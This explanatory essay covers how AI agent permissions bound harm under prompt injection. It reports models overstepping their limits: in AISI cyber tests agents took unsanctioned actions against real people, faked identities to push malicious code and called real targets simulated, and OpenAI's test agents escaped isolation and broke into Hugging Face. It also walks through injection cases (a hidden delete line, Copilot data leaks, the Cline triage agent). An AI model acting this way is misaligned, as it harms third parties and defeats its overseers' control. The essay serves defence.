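# How the permissions given to an AI agent affect harm and defence under attack

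## What an AI agent is allowed to do, and how an attacker uses it

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. An agent can send an email that a chatbot could only draft. It has no authority of its own, so a person or an organisation gives it access to a mailbox, a folder or a customer database. Anyone who manages to steer the agent can use that access too.

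Giving an agent fewer permissions should limit what an attacker who steers it can do. But it may also stop the agent from finishing legitimate work, and if the agent's job is to protect a network, it may leave the network less protected. People who build and secure agents disagree about how these effects balance out. To follow the disagreement, it helps to know how an agent acts, what its permissions cover and how an attacker can steer it.

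### How an agent acts

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes the usual design of an AI agent as a model, a set of tools and a context. A tool is a software function that the model can call, such as a web search, a mailbox reader or a command line. The context is the text the model works from, which consists of the developer's instructions, the user's request and the result of every tool call so far. The agent works in a loop. The program around the model gives it the whole context, and the model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool. If it returns a request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and gives the updated context to the model.

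Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a file named report.txt. The model has not seen the file, so its first output is a request to read it. The surrounding program reads the file and adds the text to the context, and on the next pass the model writes the summary.

A separate program, not the model, accesses the disk, and it has to present a credential, which is whatever a service demands as proof of identity or permission before it acts. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares the common kinds. A static API key is a secret string that works for anyone who holds it, so the service cannot distinguish an intended call from one that an attacker induced. A token issued under OAuth, the standard by which a user lets one application act on an account held elsewhere, grants narrower access, but an OAuth permission such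 as "email.send" does not limit who receives the mail or why. The paper concludes that a model's decision to call a tool is only a proposal, and that something outside the model must decide whether to authorise it.

### What a permission covers

An agent's permission scope is the set of actions it may take and the resources it may take them on. Formal treatments write this as a list of allowed action-resource pairs. An agent asked to summarise report.txt could do so with permission only to read that file, or with the much larger scope of permission to read, edit and delete anything in its folder.

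Scope also includes how long a permission lasts and whether the agent may pass it on. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a paper on agents that hand subtasks to other agents, shows what can go wrong when these limits aren't set. The second agent might keep a working token after the user cancels the task, or create a helper with broader tool access than it received itself. Surapani and colleagues propose giving every task an "authorization envelope", a machine-checkable statement of the permitted operations, objects, recipients, time window and depth of delegation. In practice, users write requests like "triage these tickets", and the model infers the rest.

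Agents tend to have far more access than their tasks need. Kim and colleagues found that, by default, agents had full access to all their tools and data and could call any tool at any time. An agent often inherits its access. It either signs in as the employee who uses it and can do everything that employee can, or runs under a service account (a login for software) that several programs share.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Its report, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026), found that 43% of organisations relied on shared service accounts for their agents and 31% let agents operate under human identities. It also found that 74% of respondents said agents often received more access than necessary. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid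 for the survey and helped write the questions, so the 74% figure is somewhat suspect. The other two figures are probably more reliable because they describe how organisations set up their agents rather than respondents' opinions.

Permissions also widen slowly. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance on agent identities describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access, so somebody grants a wider role instead of redesigning the existing one. Microsoft adds that connections can each seem harmless when reviewed alone, yet together let an agent do things that nobody approved as a package. For example, an agent that can read mail, open documents, update support tickets and change source code can combine data from all four systems.

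The standard remedy is least privilege, one of eight design principles for secure systems listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). Every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The first benefit Saltzer and Schroeder gave was protection against accident and error, which matters even without an attacker. They also noted that when few programs hold a privilege, there are few to audit after somebody misuses it. Another of the principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object, which is necessary to enforce narrow permissions.

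It is hard to limit an agent to the permissions its job requires, because its job is whatever the user types next. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and an outsider can check the list against the code. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, but nothing else in GitLab or the browser. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The permission to write is now an over-grant, meaning a permission the task does not need, and somebody or something has to notice and withdraw it.

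### Instructions hidden in data

Suppose someone has added a line to report.txt telling the assistant to delete the file. When the user asks for a summary, the program reads the file, and the line enters the context as text like any other. If the model follows that line, it next proposes deleting the file. This attack, called prompt injection, hides instructions in content the agent reads, which could also be a web page, an email or a log entry.

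Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command. Parameterised queries solved that problem by guaranteeing that the database never interprets input as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models can't offer such a guarantee. A model only ever predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Training a model to favour its proper instructions, or marking which passages are data, makes an injection less likely to work, but David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever prevent the attack completely.

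Some attacks don't need hidden instructions. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find the installation instructions for a program and install it. The agent finds a guide from a fake repository and follows it, and the commands in the guide download and run the attacker's script. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would have little evidence of an attack, because the user had asked the agent to follow installation instructions.

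Christodorescu and colleagues describe eleven attacks of this sort that have worked against real products. One began with a message containing a hidden prompt, sent to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. When the user made an ordinary request, such as for a summary, Copilot followed the hidden prompt. It searched for sensitive information and encoded it in a harmless-looking link, which sent the data to the attacker when the user clicked. The attacker had no access to the user's emails but could use Copilot's. Government advice now treats the risk as routine. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate released jointly with the American agency CISA (2026) and four other agencies, warns of phishing emails written to make an agent that monitors a mailbox download malware.

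### The confused deputy

People tricked programs into misusing their legitimate permissions before language models existed. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can run, was stored in a directory named SYSX and kept usage statistics there, so the engineers gave it a licence to write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler's licence covered that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

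Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds each one inadequate. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output into SYSX, but some users might legitimately want it there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and the list of forbidden names would need updating whenever somebody added another. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

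The problem, he argues, is that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the company and the user, but could not specify which it was using for a given write. He favoured using capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user without one for the billing records could not have made the compiler write to them.

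The classical confused deputy problem has a fix, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the confusion arises in how the model handles text, and a better interface will not remove it. Designers of an agent that reads untrusted content should therefore assume that, in the worst case, an attacker can use the agent's tools directly.

Writers on agents use Hardy's term "confused deputy" for two failures that require different limits on permissions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies it to an agent with more rights than its user. For example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent supplies the figures because it has access for administrative work. Limiting the agent to the rights of the person asking would prevent this. It would not prevent the deletion of report.txt, because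 the user may be entitled to delete that file, even though whoever wrote the hidden line is not. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this second kind of failure: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Preventing it requires limiting the agent's permissions to what the task needs, as well as to what the user may do.

### Choosing an action and carrying it out

At this point report.txt still exists, because the model can only request a deletion. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026), the source of the example, studies this gap between requesting an action and carrying it out. A service that accepts a broad credential will delete the file, while one that accepts only a read credential will reject the same request. The paper uses "compromise" to mean that the agent chooses an action outside its assigned task, whether or not the action goes through, and "harmful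 execution" to mean that it does go through. Permissions can prevent the execution without changing the agent's choice, which Hagverdiyev tested by replaying the same recorded requests under different permissions.

Evaluations of agents often report a single attack success rate, which doesn't separate whether the model followed the hidden instruction from whether the harmful action, such as a deletion, succeeded. This can mislead people who rely on the rate. A low rate may mean that the model ignored the instruction. It may also mean that the model followed it every time, but a permission blocked the action or the action failed for an unrelated reason. If the operator later widens the agent's permissions, the protection remains in the first case but is lost if a permission had been blocking the action.

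An assistant with a read-only credential can still produce unreliable work. An attacker could use the hidden line to instruct the model to describe a damning report as favourable. If the model complied, the user would get a false summary, and a permission check would not stop it because the agent would have made no forbidden tool call. Kim and colleagues count the final answer among the things that injected content can control, and tool permissions do not restrict that answer.

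### Harm, usefulness and two senses of defence

Counting successful attacks is not enough to compare one set of permissions with another. The comparison also needs to measure harm through the agent, which is what an attacker accomplishes with the agent's authority, and task utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. Both are needed because an assistant that is not allowed to open files can't be used to delete them, but it can't summarise them for its user either. For agents that protect a system, the comparison should also include defensive performance, which is how well the agent detects, contains and repairs attacks while keeping services running.

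"Defence" can mean either that an agent resists attacks on itself or that it protects something else. The assistant with report.txt only has to resist attacks. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes cyber-defence agents that protect other systems and may have authority to quarantine machines, revoke credentials, block traffic or change the rules on who can log in. Half of the organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey already used security or monitoring agents.

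An agent that defends other machines must also resist attack itself, because it reads alerts and logs whose contents attackers can influence. If a prompt injection succeeded against an agent that could quarantine any machine, the attacker could use it to cut off healthy ones. Removing the agent's power to quarantine prevents this, but a machine infected overnight then stays connected until a person isolates it. The same change in permissions can therefore make the agent less useful to an attacker and less able to protect other machines.

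There are three positions on these trade-offs. Advocates of narrow permissions, including Microsoft, hold that an agent should have only the access its current task requires, and only while the task lasts. Others would give defending agents broad powers in advance, arguing that an attacker will not wait while the defender asks for approval. A third group would measure everything an agent can bring about by any route, rather than the permissions it has been formally given.

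## The case for narrow permissions

Nobody knows how to build a language model that always ignores hidden instructions. Anyone who deploys an agent should therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes control its choices, and should decide beforehand what those choices can affect. This containment argument for narrow permissions holds even if models are fooled only occasionally.

There is good evidence that prompt injection sometimes works even against leading models. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites the Gray Swan IPI Arena, in which attackers made 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Another benchmark, TRAP, reported rates between 13% and 43% across six models. Even a 0.5% rate is a concern, because an attacker can usually try more than once. If attempts succeeded independently at that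 rate, 200 of them would give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording will probably resist close copies of it, but attackers can also learn from their failures.

### Assume that the model will be fooled

OWASP, an open-source community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, calls the weakness that containment is meant to remove "excessive agency". *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". An agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, whether the cause is an attacker or a badly worded request.

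OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes, which it illustrates with an assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. The developer installs a mail tool that can also send messages, and an attacker's email tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. The tool has excessive functionality, which the developer could fix by choosing one that only reads mail. The login has excessive permissions, which a read-only credential would fix. The assistant has excessive autonomy because it can send mail without approval, so the developer could require the user to press "send" on every message. Any one of these changes would stop the forwarding, and none requires the model to recognise the attack. OWASP also recommends logging and rate limits, but only to reduce the damage.

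Excessive agency ranks third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in OWASP's announcement (2026) that people securing AI must assume it "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do. On prompt injection, the new edition likewise advises designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and what its outputs may reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

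The "limited incidents" in that headline are a weak point. OWASP argues that the count understates the risk because teams work hard to stop injections, so few clean examples reach public databases. This may well be right, but OWASP could make the same argument if the risk were smaller than it thinks. The tests on models are better evidence for the premise than the incident record.

Microsoft's July 2026 guidance for administrators warns against relying on prompts, or on the belief that "the agent will only do X", where a hard authorisation boundary is needed. It recommends separate roles for reading and writing, so that an agent that gathers evidence about a fault does not automatically have permission to fix it. An agent should normally hold a minimal role and receive more access only for a particular workflow, through a credential that expires automatically, because temporary access with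 no expiry becomes permanent in practice. Microsoft also recommends that every service the agent calls check the agent's permissions again, rather than rely on an earlier program's check.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, applies the same idea to chains of agents. Tallam's design blocks the effects an injection is meant to produce and doesn't try to detect the injection itself, so even a persuasive instruction fails if carrying it out requires authority the agent lacks.

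### A formal model of scope

Muruaga, an independent researcher and OWASP contributor, has built a mathematical model of the containment argument. It covers chains of delegation, in which a user gives a task to an agent, the agent passes part of it to a sub-agent, and so on. In this model, a program outside the language model holds each agent's permissions and checks every action the agent proposes.

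An agent's scope has four parts:

S = (R, A, D, X)

R is the set of resources the agent may use, A the types of action it may take, and D the classes of data it may handle, such as public or confidential. X is a list of forbidden combinations, meaning pairs of action types that the agent may not both use in one session. When an agent delegates, the program combines the delegating agent's scope with the scope defined for the new agent's role:

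S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new agent gets only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes (the symbol ∩ means "in both"), but it is bound by every prohibition that appears in either (∪ means "in either or both"). No agent in the chain can therefore have more permissions or fewer prohibitions than the one above it. The program calculates this itself, so a manipulated agent can't give its sub-agent a power it lacks or release it from a rule.

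Suppose a bookkeeper at a small company can take four types of action on each of four resources, which makes 16 action-resource pairs. For the bank account, "create" means making a payment, and "edit" and "delete" apply to standing orders. The bookkeeper asks an agent to deal with this month's invoices, and the agent passes the payments to a sub-agent.

| Who acts | Resources | Actions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
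| Bookkeeper | Calendar, invoice folder, customer database, bank account | Read, create, edit, delete | 16 |
| Invoice agent | Invoice folder, bank account | Read, create | 4 |
| Payment sub-agent | Bank account | Create | 1 |

An attacker who takes over the payment sub-agent can reach only one of the 16 pairs. The attacker can't read the customer database or wipe the calendar, although the bookkeeper could do both.

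Two of the invoice agent's four pairs are still unnecessary. It has to read invoices and create payments, but it may also create invoices and read bank statements, because the scope lists resources and actions separately. Muruaga deals with this through a declaration of intent, which the person starting the session makes before the agent begins work. The declaration can list the actions allowed on each resource, which would cut the four pairs to two. The model can't rewrite the declaration later, and the program rejects any declaration that goes beyond the agent's scope.

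### The blast radius and why it cannot grow

Security engineers use "blast radius" for the total extent of the damage that one failure or compromise can cause. Muruaga's version takes account of both the agent's scope and a budget. Whoever runs the system gives each resource r a number between 0 and 1, blast(r), for how far the damage would spread if someone misused it. Each agent p has a ceiling on the total it may use up, and the program keeps count. The blast radius of p is then:

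BR(p) = R(p) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(p) − used(p) }

A resource is in an agent's blast radius if it is in the agent's scope and the agent has enough budget left to touch it. Muruaga's theorem is that, at every step of a delegation chain, the new agent's blast radius is contained in the previous agent's. In the bookkeeping example, if the budgets allow everything in scope, the blast radius shrinks from four resources to two and then to one. The number of pairs falls faster because the agents also lose types of action.

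The proof covers the two conditions in turn. Under the combining rule, a new agent's resources are always a subset of the previous agent's. Its budget ceiling can be no higher and the amount already used can be no lower, so its remaining budget can be no larger. Any resource that meets both conditions for the new agent must therefore have met them for the previous one. The same reasoning applies to each later delegation.

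The budget half of this proof works only if each new agent's count starts at the total that earlier agents have used. Suppose the bank account has a blast number of 0.6, and the invoice agent has used 0.5 of a ceiling of 1. The agent has 0.5 left, so it can't reach the bank account. If its sub-agent could start from zero with a ceiling of 0.8, a manipulated agent could get around its own limit by delegating the task. Under Muruaga's rule, the sub-agent starts at 0.5 and has 0.3 left, which is too little to reach the account.

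The budget limits blast radius, the length of the delegation chain, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of data, the mixing of domains, and computing cost. The person or system that starts the session sets these limits, and agents can't negotiate them.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out growth in the blast radius but does not require it to shrink. The theorem would still hold if the bookkeeper's agent passed its entire scope and budget to the sub-agent. Muruaga acknowledges this, and the default settings reduce the budget at each step so that the bound tightens.

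A smaller set of reachable resources may also be worth almost as much to an attacker. The payment sub-agent has only one pair out of 16, but that pair lets it move money. Suppose fraudulent payments could cost the company $90,000 and misuse of everything else could cost $10,000. Narrowing has then removed 94% of the pairs but only 10% of the possible loss, so the number of permissions removed does not measure the harm prevented. An operator can give the bank account a high blast number to reflect its value, but the theorem holds for any numbers applied consistently, including badly chosen ones.

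An attacker could use the remaining pair without breaking any rule, by forging an invoice that lists the attacker's account. The payment would go through because the type of action and the resource are both within the sub-agent's scope, and Muruaga's model does not check the details of individual actions, such as the recipient. The model offers two partial remedies. A ceiling on irreversible effects could limit the sub-agent to, say, two payments, and the program can require a human's approval for high-impact actions. Each approval is valid once and only for the exact action and details that the person saw, so an attacker can't reuse it for another payment. Approval helps only if the person notices that the account number is wrong.

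Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, found a similar gap in a simulation without any attacker. Two agents each handled a security incident and competed for one slot for urgent cases. A program that enforced their assignments blocked every attempt by one agent to interfere with the other's incident. But an agent's permissions still allowed it to exaggerate the severity of its own incident and push the other out of the slot.

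Kanchi also doubts that organisations can narrow permissions to individual tasks, since they grant permissions by role and rarely change them, while assignments can change every hour. This is a serious objection to narrowing permissions by hand, but a weaker one to using a program that computes a new scope at each delegation. Even then, somebody still has to define the roles and state the user's intent accurately.

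### Harmless permissions that combine into harm

Some harms require two permissions. For example, an agent can leak confidential files by email only if it can both read them and send email outside the company. If an agent with both permissions sends the files to an attacker, a system that checks each action separately will approve both the reading and the sending. This is why Microsoft advises organisations to analyse an agent's permissions together as well as one by one.

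An administrator could remove one of the two permissions, but many agents need both at different times. Muruaga instead proposes forbidding certain combinations of actions. The program keeps a record, which the model can't alter, of every type of action that agents have taken during the session. If X, the list of forbidden combinations, contains the pair "read" and "send externally", an agent may do either one, but the program then blocks the other until the session ends. Banks and consultancies have long had a similar rule that someone who has opened one client's files may not then open a competitor's. Security researchers call this the Brewer-Nash or Chinese Wall model.

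Muruaga proves a second theorem about these lists. Suppose that every outcome the operator wants to prevent requires both types of action in at least one listed pair. Then no sequence of approved actions can produce any of those outcomes, because the program refuses the second action in a pair once the first is on record. This assumes that the program considers one action at a time. Otherwise, two sub-agents could each take half of a forbidden pair before either action was on record.

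An attacker can sometimes avoid a forbidden pair by adding a step. For example, the agent might read a confidential file, write its contents somewhere else, and then send them in an internal message, and no two of those actions may be a forbidden pair. Muruaga's program can therefore also forbid longer ordered sequences, even when harmless actions come in between. In the test settings, which included banking, travel booking and office work, between three and nine pairs and at most eight longer sequences covered the outcomes Muruaga wanted to prevent. The length of the list depends on how many outcomes the operator wants to prevent, so adding tools does not necessarily make it longer.

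However, the guarantee depends on the list being complete. In one of Muruaga's tests, leaving out a single pair let 39.9% of data-theft attempts succeed, compared with none under the full list. Broad categories can also block harmless actions. If "read" covers every file, an agent that has opened the canteen menu can no longer email a supplier. Separate categories for public and confidential files would avoid that refusal.

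Some legitimate tasks need a forbidden combination of actions. To send a confidential contract to a client, for example, the agent must read the contract and then send an external email. Muruaga lets the user lift the ban on that pair for the session by declaring this intent before the agent starts work. An injection that arrives during the same session can then exploit the exception, so other controls, such as human approval, have to catch it. The program's record also covers only one session, so an attacker can get around the ban by having the agent read a file in one session and send its contents in another.

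### The Cline release

Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, was attacked in February 2026 through an agent with fairly narrow formal permissions. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the company had added the agent in December 2025 to sort the reports that users file on GitHub, where Cline keeps its source code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent would read it. The agent could read the code but write only to the reports. But it also had a command line, so a prompt injection in a report could make it run an attacker's commands.

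The agent did not hold the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline's software, which a separate automated job used every night. But the two shared a cache, which is storage that automated jobs use to avoid repeating work. An attacker who controlled the agent could use the cache to take over the release job and reach its credentials. Someone reviewing the agent's GitHub permissions would have seen nothing about publishing software. Kanchi describes the agent as sharing credentials with the release system, which is less precise than Cline's own account and obscures this lesson.

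Several human mistakes made the outcome worse. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on 1 January, but Cline did not act until Khan published it on 9 February. The company removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the service that distributes its command-line tool. Eight days later, someone used the credential that was still active to publish an unauthorised version of the tool. It stayed up for about eight hours and installed an extra program on users' machines. The program was a legitimate open-source project, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data.

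This case supports the argument for containment, since sorting reports does not require a command line and OWASP advises against giving agents such open-ended tools. Cline has since decided that any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no command line. It has also stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and has replaced its long-lived npm credentials with a method that proves the origin of each release. Microsoft recommends credentials that expire automatically, and one of these would probably have prevented the unauthorised release even after the failed clean-up.

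But the case also shows how much a description of an agent's scope has to include. Muruaga's theorem could have bounded the damage only if the scope had included the cache and everything an attacker could reach through it. Describing the agent as able to read code and write to reports would have matched GitHub's settings but badly understated the damage an attacker could do.

### The AI Security Institute tests

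The second case had no outside attacker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well agents could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

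In the most serious run, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute found no evidence that the runs caused real-world harm, although it said that in several cases the agents had failed only because people were vigilant.

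AISI had given the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools, so they did not have to break out of their test environment to get online. It had also switched off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents were trying to complete the task they had been set. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible within the intended scope, but AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

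One response would be to give clearer instructions, and another would be to rely on models to recognise when they might hurt somebody. AISI's later experiments count against the second. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often justified an attack by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results with models from other developers.

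These findings give operators reason to limit an agent's reach even when an attack is unlikely, because an agent that can recognise a harm when asked may still cause it while pursuing a task. AISI drew this conclusion in its incident report and recommended that evaluators limit in advance what a model could do beyond its remit. It also paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By October it had tightened internet access, added monitoring during runs and changed how it designs tests, and was able to resume most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

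The case gives no estimate of how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately created permissive conditions and removed safeguards that the public versions of these models have. It does show that a test environment can contain its agents even when the permissions inside it are far too broad. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls themselves. Bhushan's example of a containment failure is an incident during OpenAI's own evaluations in 2026, when models circumvented the controls that isolated them and got into other companies' systems. Narrower permissions would have helped AISI, because its agents used access that it had given them. Such permissions offer less protection against an agent that can break the program enforcing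 them, and Muruaga's theorems assume that no attacker can do that.

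## The case for giving defending agents broad permissions

An agent that protects a network may need to disconnect an infected machine, cancel a stolen credential or shut down a program that an intruder controls. Narrow permissions can prevent these actions, so some people would give the agent broad permissions before an attack.

Supporters of broad permissions argue that approval can take longer than the intrusion, and that an agent that sees only part of a network may misread the attack. They add that attackers' agents work without these limits, and that permissions fixed in advance may not fit an attack nobody foresaw.

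The White House released a national cyber strategy on 6 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026). In a passage quoted by Cyber Daily, the administration promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to defend networks and disrupt attackers, and to do so securely. This promise is weak evidence for giving defending agents broad permissions, because an agency could keep it with agents that only read logs.

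### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An intrusion in July 2026 is a better test of the four arguments, because the companies on both sides have described it. A group of agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit software flaws. Bhushan cites the incident as a containment failure. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had switched off its usual filters against cyber misuse for the test. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a software package cache, used it to reach the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the benchmark.

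Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion from the responders' side. A malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. Over a weekend, the intruder used that machine to collect credentials and move into several internal clusters (groups of machines managed together). Hugging Face was already using a language model to sort its security alerts, and the connection between several alerts revealed the intrusion.

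The company then used agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The responders had first tried leading commercial models for this work, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one published for anyone to run), on its own machines. Running it there also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

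Those filters are the only restriction that Hugging Face says hampered its analysis. It does not report that its agents lacked permission to do anything. It credits AI with detecting and analysing the attack, but not with the repairs, which included closing the way in, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. OpenAI went a little further and wrote that Hugging Face's "security team and agents" had stopped the activity. Hugging Face is the better source on its own response, and its account strongly supports letting agents read a lot during an attack, but provides little evidence on whether to let them change things without approval.

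### When approval takes longer than the intrusion

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrative access across several clusters. Their control script checked for new commands every five seconds. In one of the most important steps, an agent read a stored credential for the tool that manages access to the clusters, shortly before midnight on Saturday 11 July. By around midnight it had used the credential to list about 54 destinations and gain an administrator's view of a cluster.

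Suppose a defending agent had noticed the theft of that credential but needed a person's approval to cancel it. The person would have had to answer within minutes, late on a Saturday night. If the agent could have cancelled the credential without approval, it might have stopped the intruder before they did the rest of the damage.

But on OpenAI's side, late detection caused more delay than waiting for approval. Its agents began attacking the company's own infrastructure on 9 July, and the alert that started its response came on 19 July. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six workloads that the models had created and removed 22 administrator accounts. Earlier detection could have saved more than a week, compared with the few hours that an agent with authority to act alone might have saved.

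Hugging Face has dealt with the delay differently, by changing its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. A person who answered in ten minutes would have been fast enough for most of the 13-hour intrusion, though perhaps not for the step around midnight. One incident can't show how much time defenders will usually have. Other intruders may be faster, and OpenAI expects attackers to refine these methods.

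Acting quickly also makes mistakes more harmful. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) identifies false alarms as a major problem for defensive agents. An agent that can disconnect any machine could respond to a false alarm by disconnecting the payroll server within a second. The speed argument is therefore strongest for a few urgent actions that are easy to undo, such as suspending one credential, and much weaker for a general power to change the network.

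### Reading widely and changing widely

An attack can leave traces in many places, and each trace may look harmless on its own. A defending agent that sees only the login records might find a valid credential and conclude that an employee is working late. If it could also see that the credential had been stored on a machine that ran strange code an hour earlier, it would suspect that the credential had been stolen. An agent with a partial view may do nothing or disconnect the wrong machine.

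The July incident supports this argument. Hugging Face found the intrusion by connecting alerts, but neither company knew the whole story for several days. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved elsewhere, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies had to compare records to establish that they were probably investigating the same incident.

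However, this argument supports broad authority to read, not to make changes. An agent could read every log in a company without being able to switch off a single machine. Much of the dispute arises because "broad access" can mean either kind of authority. Supporters may be thinking of reading logs, while opponents may be thinking of the power to disconnect a hospital's servers. Both could accept an agent that reads widely and changes little, which Microsoft's advice to separate the roles for reading and writing would allow.

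Reading also has risks, because permission to read a password is in effect permission to do whatever the password allows. The OpenAI agent at Hugging Face got much of its power by reading a credential, and other agents later read more secrets from the clusters. A defending agent that reads widely should therefore not have access to where a company stores its passwords and keys. It may still come across some elsewhere, since the attack log at Hugging Face referred to credentials.

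The more an agent reads, the more text written by attackers it is likely to encounter. Shahriar and colleagues describe an experiment by Pasquini and colleagues in which attackers targeted agents that manage IT systems. The attackers planted text in telemetry, the records that systems automatically produce about their own activity. They succeeded 90% of the time on average against agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and got past three tools meant to detect such text. Those models are old, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones, but attackers can still plant text in telemetry. Giving an agent broad read access is therefore a reason to be more careful about what it may change.

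### Attackers without limits

Attackers don't need anyone's permission, and AI may increase this advantage. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that a shortage of skilled attackers once protected most organisations. A sophisticated attack took months of expert work, so attackers saved such attacks for valuable targets and used generic tools on everyone else. Agents can tailor attacks to thousands of targets at little extra cost, so an attacker can make money even if most attempts fail.

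Zhuo and colleagues also argue that safeguards built into models can't solve this problem, because an attacker can run an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Recent evidence supports this worry. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the successor to the model that Hugging Face used. They found that it could build complete cyber exploits on its own, and that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer and reports that its own safeguarded models resisted the same techniques. They acknowledge that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3.

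The main figures on the freedom given to each side's agents come from Shahriar and colleagues, who classified 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems from the research literature by how much each may do without human involvement.

| Level | What the system may do | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Make recommendations only | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | Assist a human operator | 3 | 15 |
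| 2 | Carry out parts of a task, with approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | Carry out a whole task with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |

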